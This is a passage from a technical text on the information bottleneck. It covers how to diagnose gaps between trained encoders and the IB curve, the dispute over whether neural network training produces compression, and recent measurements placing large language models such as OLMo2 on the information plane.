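Only the first bracket measures a real shortfall in the encoder. The second is at most s, because the slope of the curve never exceeds 1, and it is zero where the curve is flat. With s = 0.5 and d = 0.1, an encoder for the digits that lies on the curve at (2, 2) would appear at (2.5, 1.9) and seem to fall 0.6 bits below the curve. Sampling error can widen or narrow this gap.

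Three tests leave the encoder unchanged, so it makes sense to do them first:

1. To check for sampling error, repeat the measurement with fresh noise and other examples. A gap smaller than the spread of these estimates is not evidence of a shortfall.
2. To check for a loose compression bound, replace it with the Monte Carlo estimate. The distance the point moves left estimates s.
3. To check for a mismatched decoder, freeze the encoder and train a larger decoder. The rise in I(T;Y) is a lower bound on d.

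The third test needs separate data for fitting and testing only when the limit is calculated for the population. When it is calculated for the training set, the new decoder can be fitted and tested on the same training examples, with fresh noise for the final measurement, because those examples are the whole distribution.

A gap that remains after these tests comes from the encoder. Either the optimiser missed a better solution or the network can't represent one. More seeds, longer training and warm starts test the optimiser. A stronger test is to construct a good solution by hand and train from there. For the digits, we can first train the encoder to map each class to its own fixed point, then continue with the IB objective. If this run reaches a better objective than the runs from random weights, the optimiser missed a better solution in those runs.

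If every start reaches the same objective, the next step is to train a wider or deeper encoder. If the objective improves, the old encoder was too restricted. The number of values T can take is a less likely obstacle in classification. The standard bound on how many values are needed grows with the number of inputs, but *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (Hirche and Winter, 2020) proves that the IB curve can be approximated with a number of values that depends only on the tolerated error and the number of labels.

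The form of the noise can also restrict an encoder. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that their Gaussian-noise network can't represent the encoder that randomly sends either the label or a blank. When labels are deterministic, this restriction need not keep the network below the limit. If all images of a digit have the same noiseless output, T depends only on the digit and lies on the diagonal, even when the clusters overlap. Any real shortfall on the rising part of the curve is therefore I(X;T|Y), the information that distinguishes images of the same digit. Estimating I(X;T) separately within each class shows which digits contribute to the shortfall.

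### Points above the limit

An upper bound on I(X;T) moves a point to the right of its true position, and a lower bound on I(T;Y) moves it down. Both shifts are away from the forbidden region, so if the bounds are valid, only sampling error can put a point above the correct limit. If a point lies further above the limit than sampling error can explain, the estimates or the limit must be wrong.

A common mistake is to plot a lower bound on I(X;T) on the horizontal axis. In the earlier two-cluster example with a/σ = 1, the true I(X;T) is 0.486 bits and the pairwise lower bound is 0.316 bits. If the clusters are the two classes, I(T;Y) is also 0.486 bits, so the plotted point can lie 0.17 bits above the diagonal even though the encoder is optimal. Mixing units has a similar effect, since ten perfect clusters appear at 2.30 on an axis in nats and 3.32 on an axis in bits.

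Other causes come from the network. If the measurement adds noise that the decoder does not receive, the two coordinates describe different representations. If the label reaches T by a route other than X, for example through an encoder that normalises each class separately, the condition that the diagonal depends on no longer holds.

H(Y) minus cross-entropy can't exceed the H(Y) used to calculate it, because cross-entropy is never negative. If the ceiling is H(Y), a point above it must therefore come from another estimator, or the ceiling must have been calculated for different data. For example, one H(Y) might be log₂ 10 bits for one dataset, while the other comes from the true label frequencies of another. If the ceiling is the population's I(X;Y), training points may lie above it without any mistake, as the 20% noise example showed.

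A loose upper bound on I(X;T) can also make a good result look worse than it is. For two classes with a/σ = 4, the true point is (1, 1), but the VIB bound places it at I(X;T) = 2.04 bits. The point still lies on the flat part of the curve, with no vertical gap, but the network wrongly appears to store an extra bit about each input. Plotting both an upper and a lower bound on I(X;T) turns each point into a horizontal bar. If the bar reaches the curve, the encoder may be optimal.

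### Tests on problems with known curves

We can test a whole method on a problem with a known answer. Chen and colleagues tested their neural mapping method this way on two small problems. The first has nine equally likely inputs and two labels, and the probability of one label rises from 10% to 90% in equal steps across the inputs. Its ceiling works out to 0.213 bits. In the second, X is a standard Gaussian and Y is X plus independent noise of the same variance. The ceiling is 0.5 bits, and the limit at I(X;T) = 1 bit is 0.339 bits. For the network, they divided Y into 100 intervals of width 0.2.

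Chen and colleagues ran the method with samples of 32, 64 and 128, and its curves moved closer to the exact ones as the sample grew. A likely reason is that the loss takes the logarithm of an average over random draws. For a fixed network, this makes the loss too high on average, and the excess shrinks as the number of draws increases. They plot the remaining gaps but don't report their size, which makes the test hard to compare with others, especially as an error of 0.02 bits would be almost a tenth of the first problem's vertical range.

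On MNIST, the mapping method's points almost coincide with the curve, while the VIB points follow it only roughly. The difference has several causes, since VIB also had to learn the digits from pixels and its compression bound is loose for separate clusters. Measuring the VIB encoders again with a Monte Carlo estimate would show how much of their gap came from the loose bound.

Yu and colleagues compared their matrix-based method with the same MNIST limit. They trained a three-layer network with a 256-unit bottleneck at different values of β and report that the models converge well to the limit. They also state that no solution can lie above it. This bound holds for Shannon's mutual information, but the compression term in their objective is the matrix-based I_α.

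Suppose a deterministic layer sends two equally common classes to two points whose distance equals the kernel width w. The similarity between the points is exp(−½) = 0.61, so the matrix has eigenvalues of 0.80 and 0.20. If the inputs are all very different from one another and α is close to 1, I_α(X;T) is 0.72 bits. A decoder can separate the classes perfectly, so I(T;Y) is 1 bit and the layer's position on the information plane is above the diagonal. The rule Yu and colleagues use to set w makes this unlikely for tight clusters, but agreement with the Shannon limit depends on the choice of w.

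MNIST is also an easy test, because any encoder that depends only on the digit lies on the curve. Noisy labels make the test harder. In the 20% noise example, the population limit on I(T;Y) is 0.164 bits at I(X;T) = 0.5 bits, and an encoder that sends the true class half the time and a blank otherwise reaches 0.139 bits. A method has to be accurate to about 0.01 bits to tell the two apart. Using several independent copies of the noisy bit brings the problem closer in size to real data while keeping the curve exact.

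### Diagnosing a plot

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training points above the population limit | The network fits random label errors | Compare with the training-set limit, then measure on held-out data |
| Held-out points above the population limit | Leaked labels or a wrong noise estimate | Check the data split, and collect several labels per input |
| Points above the diagonal | A lower bound on I(X;T), mixed units, or noise that the decoder doesn't receive | Recalculate both coordinates from the same noisy T, in bits |
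| Points above H(Y) | H(Y) comes from other data, or the estimator is faulty | Recalculate H(Y) from the measured sample, and use cross-entropy |
| Points on the flat part, far to the right | Little compression, or a loose bound | Replace the bound with a Monte Carlo estimate |
| I(T;Y) rises with a new decoder | Decoder mismatch | Keep the encoder frozen and try larger decoders until the rise stops |
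| Different seeds give different objectives | Failed optimisation | Use more seeds, warm starts and a solution built by hand |
| All seeds agree, but below the curve | A restricted encoder | Widen or deepen the encoder |
| A point on the curve with a poor objective | The run collapsed or stopped at the wrong place | Compare the objective with the maximum of F(r) − βr |
| The gap changes sign between samples | Sampling error | Use more examples and report the spread |

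## Following a network through the plane during training

A training path follows each layer through the plane from epoch to epoch, whereas the measurements so far describe a network after training. The networks usually have no penalty on I(X;T), so any compression has to come from the training process. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether training produces compression.

### Making a path

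1. Choose the epochs at which to save the weights. Early changes are the fastest, so a roughly logarithmic schedule works well, such as epochs 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.
2. Load each saved network, run the same inputs through it and record the activations of every layer.
3. Estimate I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for each layer, treating the whole layer as one T, with the same estimator settings at every epoch.
4. Plot one point per layer and epoch, and join each layer's points in order of time.
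5. Repeat with other initial weights, and show some single runs beside the average.

Single runs matter because paths can differ a lot, and their average can show a phase that no single network went through. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, describes experiments by Chelombiev and colleagues in which the initial weights determined whether I(X;T) rose and then fell, fell and then rose, only rose, or stayed the same.

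In an ordinary deterministic layer, I(X;T) is infinite or constant, so the first studies used binning, which divides each unit's activation range into intervals and replaces each activation with the number of its interval. T is then a list of interval numbers, one per unit. The input determines the list, so I(X;T) equals H(T), which we can calculate by counting how many inputs share each list.

### The two-phase claim

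Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a task small enough that they could go through every possible input. Each input has one bit for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label is a single bit whose probability stays the same when the sphere is rotated, so the patterns fall into 64 groups, and a perfect encoder could merge the patterns within each group. The labels are slightly random, with I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits.

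Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with up to seven fully connected layers, with widths of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, and tanh activations. They used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples, without any explicit regularisation. They sorted each activation into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and calculated both coordinates over all 4,096 patterns. They did this for 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples, typically 85% of the patterns.

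The average paths bent sharply. During the first few hundred epochs I(T;Y) rose, which they called the fitting phase. For most of the remaining epochs, up to about 10,000, I(X;T) fell, which they called the compression phase. The layers nearest the output compressed first. A first hidden layer of 12 units stayed in the upper right corner and lost no information about either variable. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the information about the label.

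Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to noise in the gradients. Early in training, the average gradient was much larger than its fluctuations from batch to batch, so the weights drifted steadily towards lower error. After about 350 epochs the fluctuations dominated, and the weights moved almost at random among settings with a small training error. They argued that this diffusion leads to the most random distribution of weights that the training error allows, and that it maximises H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input, so I(X;T) would have to fall. They found the same change in the gradients on MNIST, though they did not estimate information paths there. They believed that the compression largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

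### Other activation functions and noiseless training

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019; earlier version at ICLR 2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested the claim by changing one part of the experiment at a time. They first reproduced the tanh result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. Because ReLU activations have no upper limit, they divided the range between the smallest and largest activations over the whole training run into 100 equal bins. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

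The same difference appeared on MNIST with the pairwise-distance estimate and an assumed noise variance of 0.1. Two other activation functions fitted the pattern. Softsign, which levels off at both ends like tanh but more slowly, gave modest compression, while softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, gave none.

Saxe and colleagues attributed the compression to saturation. As the weights grow during training, more tanh activations fall close to −1 or 1, where they share the outermost bins. To test this, the researchers made the bins equally wide in a unit's net input instead of its output, which made the bins near −1 and 1 extremely narrow. Compression then disappeared from most layers of the same kind of tanh network.

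They also studied linear networks, for which a formula gives the information exactly once we assume a noise level. I(X;T) did not fall in these networks either. In one experiment, only 30 of the 100 inputs were relevant to the task. The information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, while I(X;T) for the whole input kept rising. A layer can therefore discard irrelevant information without moving left on the plane. This loss occurred during fitting, not in a later phase.

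Two results count against the gradient-noise explanation. Tanh networks compressed about as much as before when every update used the entire training set, which removes the random fluctuations. The gradients of ReLU networks also changed from drift to fluctuation, but these networks did not compress. Saxe and colleagues add the theoretical objection that a random distribution of weights describes how training runs differ, and doesn't imply that any one of the resulting networks leaves the most uncertainty about its input.

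Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that the original authors replied while Saxe and colleagues' paper was under public review on OpenReview. In a comment titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", the original authors argued that the critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers. Noshad and colleagues later developed another estimator, based on hashing, and did find both phases with ReLU. These opposite results for similar networks suggested that much of the disagreement came from the estimators.

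### The same activations with different bins

A single tanh unit can show the effect of the bin width. Suppose its input x takes eight equally likely values, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5 and ±2, and the label is the sign of x. The activation is tanh(wx), and training raises the weight w from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 2. The table gives the activations for the positive inputs, and the negative inputs give the same values with a minus sign.

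| Weight | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.0997 | 0.1489 | 0.1974 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.2449 | 0.4621 | 0.6351 | 0.7616 |
| w = 2 | 0.7616 | 0.9640 | 0.9951 | 0.9993 |

Now sort these activations into equal bins with an edge at zero. With bins 0.5 wide and w = 0.5, four bins contain two inputs each, so the estimate of I(X;T) is 2 bits. At w = 2, all four positive inputs share one bin and all four negative inputs share another, which leaves 1 bit. Other widths give different histories, in bits:

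| Bin width | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 1.81 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The estimated I(X;T) rises and then falls with bins of 0.5 or 0.1, but the same activations give a flat line with the widest or the narrowest bins. The true I(X;T) is 3 bits throughout, because the eight inputs always produce eight different activations. I(T;Y) is 1 bit in every case, because no bin contains both a positive and a negative input.

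*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* includes the corresponding test on the original seven-layer architecture. As the bins shrank, the curves for all layers approached a constant 12 bits, the entropy of the 4,096 patterns.

### Clustering and real loss of information

"Compression" can mean that the plotted number falls, that the representation forms clusters, or that the true I(X;T) falls. In the example with bins of 0.5, the plotted number falls between the last two weights. The activations also cluster, with three of the four positive ones within 0.036 of each other at w = 2, but the true I(X;T) stays the same.

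The true I(X;T) can fall only if the network itself loses detail, for instance through noise that the next layer also receives. If the tanh unit added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its output, I(X;T) would fall from about 2 bits at w = 0.5 to less than 1.5 bits at w = 2.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues built networks of this kind in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during training and measurement. Small amounts of noise hardly changed the networks' accuracy. On MNIST, a convolutional network averaged 50 errors without noise and 51 with a noise level of 0.1.

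In a noisy tanh network on the 12-bit task, with a noise level of 0.005, the true I(X;T) rose and then fell. The fifth hidden layer has three units, so Goldfeld and colleagues could plot its activations directly. The points spread out until about epoch 28, while I(X;T) grew. Around epoch 80, points from the same class began to gather, and I(X;T) dropped. Saturation later pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations, and I(X;T) dropped further.

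When the training was repeated with a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of length one, most units no longer saturated. Tight clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. This is the best evidence that clustering causes the fall in I(X;T), because I(X;T) changed when the penalty changed the clustering. Clusters can also form without saturation. A small network with leaky ReLU units also compressed, as did a noisy linear network, which projected the data into fewer dimensions.

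Even a true fall in I(X;T) depends on the noise level. With little noise, inputs of the same class start out distinguishable and merge as their cluster tightens, which lowers I(X;T). With a lot of noise, they are indistinguishable from the beginning, so the only visible change is that the classes separate, which raises I(X;T).

The estimates can also miss clustering. For a deterministic convolutional network on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues divided each activation into just two bins and still found an entropy close to log₂ 10,000 in every layer at every epoch, because the layers had so many units that almost every one of the 10,000 images got its own pattern. But the distances between activations showed clustering in the fully connected layers, where images of the same digit had moved closer together than images of different digits.

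| Network | Plotted I(X;T) falls | Representation clusters | True I(X;T) falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic tanh, 30 bins | yes | yes | no |
| Deterministic convolutional, two bins | no | yes | no |
| Noisy tanh | yes | yes | yes |
| Noisy tanh, perpendicular weights | hardly | no tight clusters | hardly |

### Exact values in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the dispute over estimators by making the binning part of the network. During training, each layer rounded its activations to one of 256 levels before passing them on. Because the activations are discrete, we can calculate I(X;T) exactly on a finite set of inputs by counting.

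They trained the original architecture for 8,000 epochs on the 12-bit task, with 50 repetitions for each activation function. With tanh, I(X;T) fell in the last hidden layer and the output layer but stayed near its maximum in the earlier layers. With ReLU, it fell only in the output layer. So compression in a tanh layer need not be a measurement artefact, and the critics' main observation about ReLU holds in the same setting.

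One MNIST experiment used ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. The narrow layers compressed slightly around epoch 1,500, but the network reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and nearly all their layers stayed at the maximum I(X;T) throughout training. Coarser rounding, to 16 levels, made more layers distinguishable on the plane but gave a worse fit to the data. A plot with coarse bins can therefore leave out details that the network uses.

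Nothnagel and Geiger object that such values may also be unreliable. A layer of eight units with 256 levels each has about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and by their rule a reliable estimate would take about 10³⁵ samples. The objection is serious for the MNIST results if we read them as statements about handwritten digits in general. It is much weaker for the 12-bit task, because the 4,096 input patterns are the entire population rather than a sample.

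### The review of 2020 and networks with dropout

By 2020, Geiger's table of experiments listed 20 entries. Six report compression, five report none, and nine report mixed results. The five that report none include a paper on infinitely wide networks that Shwartz-Ziv himself wrote with Alemi.

Geiger concludes that results from different estimators can't contradict each other, because the plots show different quantities under the same axis labels. In deterministic networks, most reported compression is compatible with a geometric change, either activations forming clusters or the whole representation shrinking relative to the bins or the assumed noise. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can cause shrinkage, which may be why several ReLU networks compressed only when trained with it.

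Dropout lets researchers study noise that people use in training. The usual version switches units off at random. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, prove that this doesn't make I(X;T) finite for continuous inputs, because with some probability every unit stays on and T contains the exact activations. Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random number centred on 1, which keeps I(X;T) finite under mild conditions.

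Adilova and colleagues measured the dropout layer in a convolutional and a fully connected network on MNIST, and in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Their Monte Carlo estimates of I(X;T) fell clearly during training, while binned estimates of the same layers did not. Shrinking activations can't explain this fall, because the noise is multiplicative: scaling all the activations by the same factor also scales the noise, so I(X;T) doesn't change. Clustering remains a possible cause, but Adilova and colleagues did not establish what caused the fall.

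They also trained networks with a penalty on I(X;T). With a weak penalty, a full-size network first gained information about its input and then lost some. A network with a quarter of the filters gained information throughout training and ended at about the same level. So the size of a network can affect whether its path bends to the left, even when the path ends in about the same place.

### Comparing layers

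Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so neither coordinate can increase from one layer to the next. At any epoch, the true values therefore move down and to the left from the first layer to the output. Binned estimates can break this rule because the network passes on the original activations, not the binned ones.

The estimate also depends on the layer's width. Two units with 30 bins each allow only 900 patterns, so the estimate cannot exceed 9.8 bits, however much information the layer retains. Geiger describes a network in which a layer of 12 units followed a layer of two. The wider layer appeared to contain more information about the input than the narrow layer it was computed from, which is impossible for the true values.

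Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also claimed that their trained layers lay on or very close to the IB curve, each at its own slope. Deeper layers corresponded to a higher price on I(X;T), as if the network moved down the curve layer by layer and exchanged prediction for compression. If the classifier makes no errors, this exchange is impossible. Let Ŷ be its output and T₁ to Tₖ its hidden layers. Then

H(Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Tₖ;Y) ≥ I(Ŷ;Y) = H(Y).

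The first and last terms are equal, so every term between them is equal too. If a hidden layer had lost any information about the label, no later layer could have restored it, and the output would contain errors. The layers can differ only in I(X;T), so they lie along the horizontal ceiling of the plane. They can compress until I(X;T) falls to H(Y) without losing any information about the label, so they do not represent different trade-offs between compression and prediction. Kolchinsky and colleagues raised this point in their 2018 paper on deterministic labels.

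Even when the network makes a few errors, its layers can differ only slightly in I(T;Y). With ten balanced classes and 1% error, Fano's inequality puts I(T;Y) at no less than about 3.21 bits in every layer, so no two layers can differ by more than about 0.11 bits. In the original experiment, the output of the network with six hidden layers reached the full relevant information within 400 epochs. The labels in that experiment were also almost fully determined by the inputs, so the optimum for most values of β lies close to the same corner of the plane. Matching each layer to a different β is therefore weak evidence that the layers make different trade-offs.

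Geiger cites a fully connected network with 96.93% accuracy on MNIST whose last layer had an estimated I(T;Y) of about 1 bit. By Fano's inequality, I(T;Y) must be at least 3.0 bits at that accuracy, so the estimate missed most of the information about the label.

### The evidence up to 2026

Both results still appear in the literature. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) uses variational estimates and reports a fitting phase and a compression phase. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites one study that found no compression with ReLU on MNIST and another that found both phases in VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) still studies fully connected networks.

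The largest recent experiment uses hidden units that output only 0 or 1, which keeps the information finite. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 such networks for 3,000 epochs each, on the 12-bit task, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured mainly layers of ten units or fewer, because 10,000 test images are enough for a reliable estimate with about ten binary units. In a large majority of the experiments, I(X;T) ended at least 25% below its maximum, so the true information does fall in these small layers.

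But the order of events differed from the 2017 account. In the paths that Nothnagel and Geiger show, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. In a CIFAR-10 network, it fell before I(T;Y) had increased much. On Fashion-MNIST, the last hidden layer of one network compressed for a while, then regained information until it nearly matched the layer before it. By then, the last layer was probably just relabelling the previous layer's patterns. Their 25% figure includes cases like this because it compares the end of training only with the maximum.

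*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why the first phase is sometimes missing. If the initial network discards information about both the input and the label, training has to increase I(T;Y), and I(X;T) must rise with it. If the initial network already preserves this information, neither has to rise. Binary networks fit the second case, because random weights spread the inputs over many patterns of zeros and ones. Real-valued networks with small initial weights look like the first case when we bin their activations, which occupy only a few bins. For the later phase, the paper proves a connection between the loss of superfluous information and the shrinking spread of representations within each class. This agrees with the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues observed in noisy networks.

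Supporters of the original account can still argue that some networks lose information about their inputs without any penalty on I(X;T), as the noisy, quantised and binary networks do. The quantised tanh network is also close to the one in the 2017 experiment. Critics can reply that this is not a general law of training, because ReLU layers in the quantised version of the same network didn't compress, and wide layers often keep every input distinct while classifying well. The gradient-noise explanation has the weakest support, since tanh networks compress just as much when trained without gradient noise.

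## Placing large language models in the plane

The networks in the dispute over training phases were small enough that researchers could measure them on every possible input, or on a whole test set. Large language models are far bigger and have far more possible inputs. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) plots them on the information plane by using an estimator that needs less computation and replacing X and Y with short pieces of text.

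### Contexts as inputs, continuations as targets

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At any position, X is the text up to and including the current token, T is the vector that a layer computes there, and Y is the text that follows. Y could also be the next token alone, but Conklin and colleagues use the longer continuation because predictions at later positions also depend on T, so their errors help shape T during training.

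Researchers cannot estimate either coordinate directly with whole contexts. As in other deterministic networks, I(X;T) would mostly reflect the entropy of the input text. The data also cover a tiny fraction of the possible longer sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four, but 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens contain at most about 5.1 million positions.

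Conklin and colleagues therefore replace X with the last one to four tokens and Y with the same number of tokens that follow. The model still reads the whole passage, so the same token produces different vectors in different contexts. The estimates for one, two and three tokens settle by about 5,000 passages, but those for four remain noisy.

### The soft-entropy estimator

Binning every unit would take too much memory in a model with 64 layers of 5,120 units, and clustering would have to run separately for each layer and checkpoint. Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), introduced a method that needs only one pass through the data:

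1. Scale each vector T to length one, which places it on a sphere.
2. Draw 100 random directions on the same sphere.
3. Calculate the cosine between T and each direction, divide it by a temperature ε, and apply softmax, which turns the 100 results into positive weights that add up to one.
4. Average the weights over all positions, separately for each layer.
5. Calculate the entropy of each layer's average, divide by log 100, and average over the layers.
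6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the positions with each particular token, and average the results according to how common the tokens are. Subtracting this from the entropy in step 5 gives I(X;T).
7. Do the same with the following token to get I(T;Y).

For example, suppose there are four directions and two equally common tokens, with average weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). Each set of weights has an entropy of 1.357 bits. Their average, (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), has an entropy of 1.722 bits, so the estimate is the difference, 0.365 bits, or 0.18 after dividing by log₂ 4. If each token always produces its own vector, the true I(X;T) is 1 bit.

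The estimate is lower because it measures the information in a direction drawn at random with these weights. The drawn direction is a noisy copy of T, so the estimate can't exceed the true value except through sampling error. With 100 directions, it also can't exceed 6.6 bits.

The temperature controls the amount of noise. At a very high ε all the weights are equal and both coordinates are zero, while at a very low ε each vector belongs entirely to its nearest direction. Conklin and colleagues set it from the number of dimensions d and directions n, at roughly

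ε = 1/√(2d ln n).

For 4,096 dimensions and 100 directions, ε is about 0.005. A vector's cosine with a random direction is typically about 0.016 in size, so the scores that enter the softmax are about 3 in size. This calibration keeps the scores similar across models of different widths, but it doesn't make the chosen amount of noise correct.

The thesis tested the estimator on Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, whose true entropy is known. The estimator was more accurate than binning and slightly less accurate than clustering, especially in higher dimensions. Language model representations have thousands of dimensions and are unlikely to be Gaussian, so this test only partly supports the method.

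### The OLMo2 path

OLMo2 is a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Conklin and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter version on 10,000 passages from C4, a broad crawl of the web. When X and Y are each one token, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rise at first. I(X;T) then falls slowly for most of training while I(T;Y) stays about level. In the interview *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* (Bhatia, 2026), Conklin compares the shape of this path to a 7.

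The second phase begins roughly when the model's loss on C4 starts to level off. With three or four tokens on each side of a position, both coordinates fall in this phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because longer stretches of text before and after a position are so alike that the model can't compress one without the other.

The path has the same two phases when the analysis uses 50 directions instead of 100, weights every token equally, or replaces C4 with exam questions or instruction data. These checks don't vary the temperature, but they make the shape of the path the best-supported part of the result.

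A fall in I(X;T) for single tokens doesn't show that T retains less information about the whole context. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, a larger share of the information is about the current token, and a smaller share is about earlier tokens, than in the bigger models. A model could therefore move left on the single-token plot by losing information about the current token while gaining information about its context. Averaging over layers adds a similar ambiguity, because a strong fall in a few layers can outweigh a rise in others.

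*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest independent evidence, but it uses a different measure, the effective rank of the last token's vectors, which is roughly the number of directions they spread over. In the open model families OLMo2 and Pythia, the effective rank collapsed during the first training steps, grew two- to threefold and then shrank. In the 7B OLMo2 model, it may have grown and shrunk again late in training.

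Effective rank does not directly measure information about X or Y. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in the 7B OLMo2 model, its accuracy on science questions dropped from 97% to 16%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy stayed at 97%. The directions with little variance contain information the task needs, so a drop in effective rank is not evidence that the model has discarded only irrelevant information.

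### Model size and the amount of training text

The 32B OLMo2 model follows much the same path as the 7B. The 1B model completes the expansion but then oscillates and drifts slowly away from the diagonal. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress late in training.

Their appendix complicates this. The smaller of two Pythia models compresses, while the larger is still expanding near the end. Both read the same text, about 7.5% as much as OLMo2 1B. SmolLM2, a family of small models trained on much more text, behaves more like OLMo2 1B. Dividing the number of training tokens by the number of parameters puts the five runs in a clearer order:

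| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 43 | still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | 214 | compresses |
| OLMo2 7B | 4 trillion | 570 | compresses |
| OLMo2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 | oscillates and drifts away from the diagonal |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 6,500 | compresses somewhat but stays away from the diagonal |

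This fits Conklin and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data. A model trained on too little text hasn't started to compress, while one trained on too much text for its size can't compress. In the thesis, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on about 730 tokens per parameter, also compressed late, although that result concerns total entropy. Li and colleagues likewise saw their phases in models below 1 billion parameters. But the families differ in their data and training recipes too, so five runs can't separate these causes.

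### How close to optimal?

Conklin and colleagues placed 75 trained open-weight models on the plane. Most lie near the diagonal, I(T;Y) = I(X;T), and with three tokens of context they cluster around the same part of it. The researchers describe this as convergence to near-optimal compression and measure it with the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which is 1 on the diagonal.

The diagonal is the data-processing bound, however, which is generally looser than the true IB curve, according to a footnote in the study. For the noisy bit in the earlier examples, the best encoder that retains half a bit of information about the input has a ratio of 0.61, and the ratio varies between 0.53 and 0.64 along the curve. An encoder with a ratio below 1 can therefore still be optimal, and two optimal encoders can have different ratios. For text, the gap between the diagonal and the curve is unknown.

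Conklin and colleagues reply that the curve is a straight line until it levels off, and that the models are far below that point. They calculated the curve numerically for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, using 300,000 sentences, and found that it levelled off at I(X;Y), as expected. This confirms where the curve levels off, but not its shape before that point. They put the normalised I(X;Y) at 0.7 and the highest I(X;T) of any model, with single tokens, at 0.15, which is about 1 bit of a possible 6.6. The two figures are comparable only if they use the same divisor, and I(X;Y) does not depend on the 100 directions.

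The curve may still be close to the diagonal at such low values. For example, if a corpus mixes two languages that rarely alternate, the language of one token almost determines the language of the next, and vice versa. A T that retained only the language would then have a ratio close to 1. The diagonal doesn't show whether English web text has enough structure of this kind, so that has to be measured.

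Short contexts cause a more basic problem because they break the chain Y–X–T. T depends on the whole passage, so it can carry information about the next token that the current token lacks. Suppose a passage repeats two random, independent tokens in the pattern a, b, a, b. When the current token is b, a model that stores only a can predict the next token exactly but retains no information about the current one. Its point lies on the vertical axis, above the diagonal that supposedly bounds it. Some four-token estimates cross the diagonal. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, but crossings would be possible even without sampling error.

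Sparse data also push the ratio towards 1. If every four-token sequence in a sample occurs only once, the tokens before a position and the tokens after it each identify the same single vector. The two information estimates are then identical, and the ratio is exactly 1 even for an untrained network. This effect may partly explain why longer contexts were found to bring models closer to the bound. Repeating the measurement with the contexts shuffled among the positions would show how much the effect contributes.

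### The ratio and benchmark scores

A ratio can be useful for comparing models without measuring their distance from the optimum. For 47 models from six families, Conklin and colleagues compared single-token measurements on C4 with average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They used rank correlations:

| Measurement | Correlation with average score |
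|---|---|
| I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y) | 0.08 |
| I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 |

Models that retain less about the current token tend to score better, and the ratio predicts scores better than either coordinate. But a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. Models from one family often share data and methods, so 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent training runs would. Better models devote a larger share of their information to the preceding tokens, which could explain why they retain less about the current token even if they don't compress more overall.

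The ratio predicts scores on individual benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but its correlation with instruction following is only 0.07. *From Tokens to Thoughts*, a bottleneck study of more than 40 language models, gives another reason for caution. It compares the models' word embeddings with human categories and finds that the models compress aggressively but miss fine distinctions in meaning that people retain.

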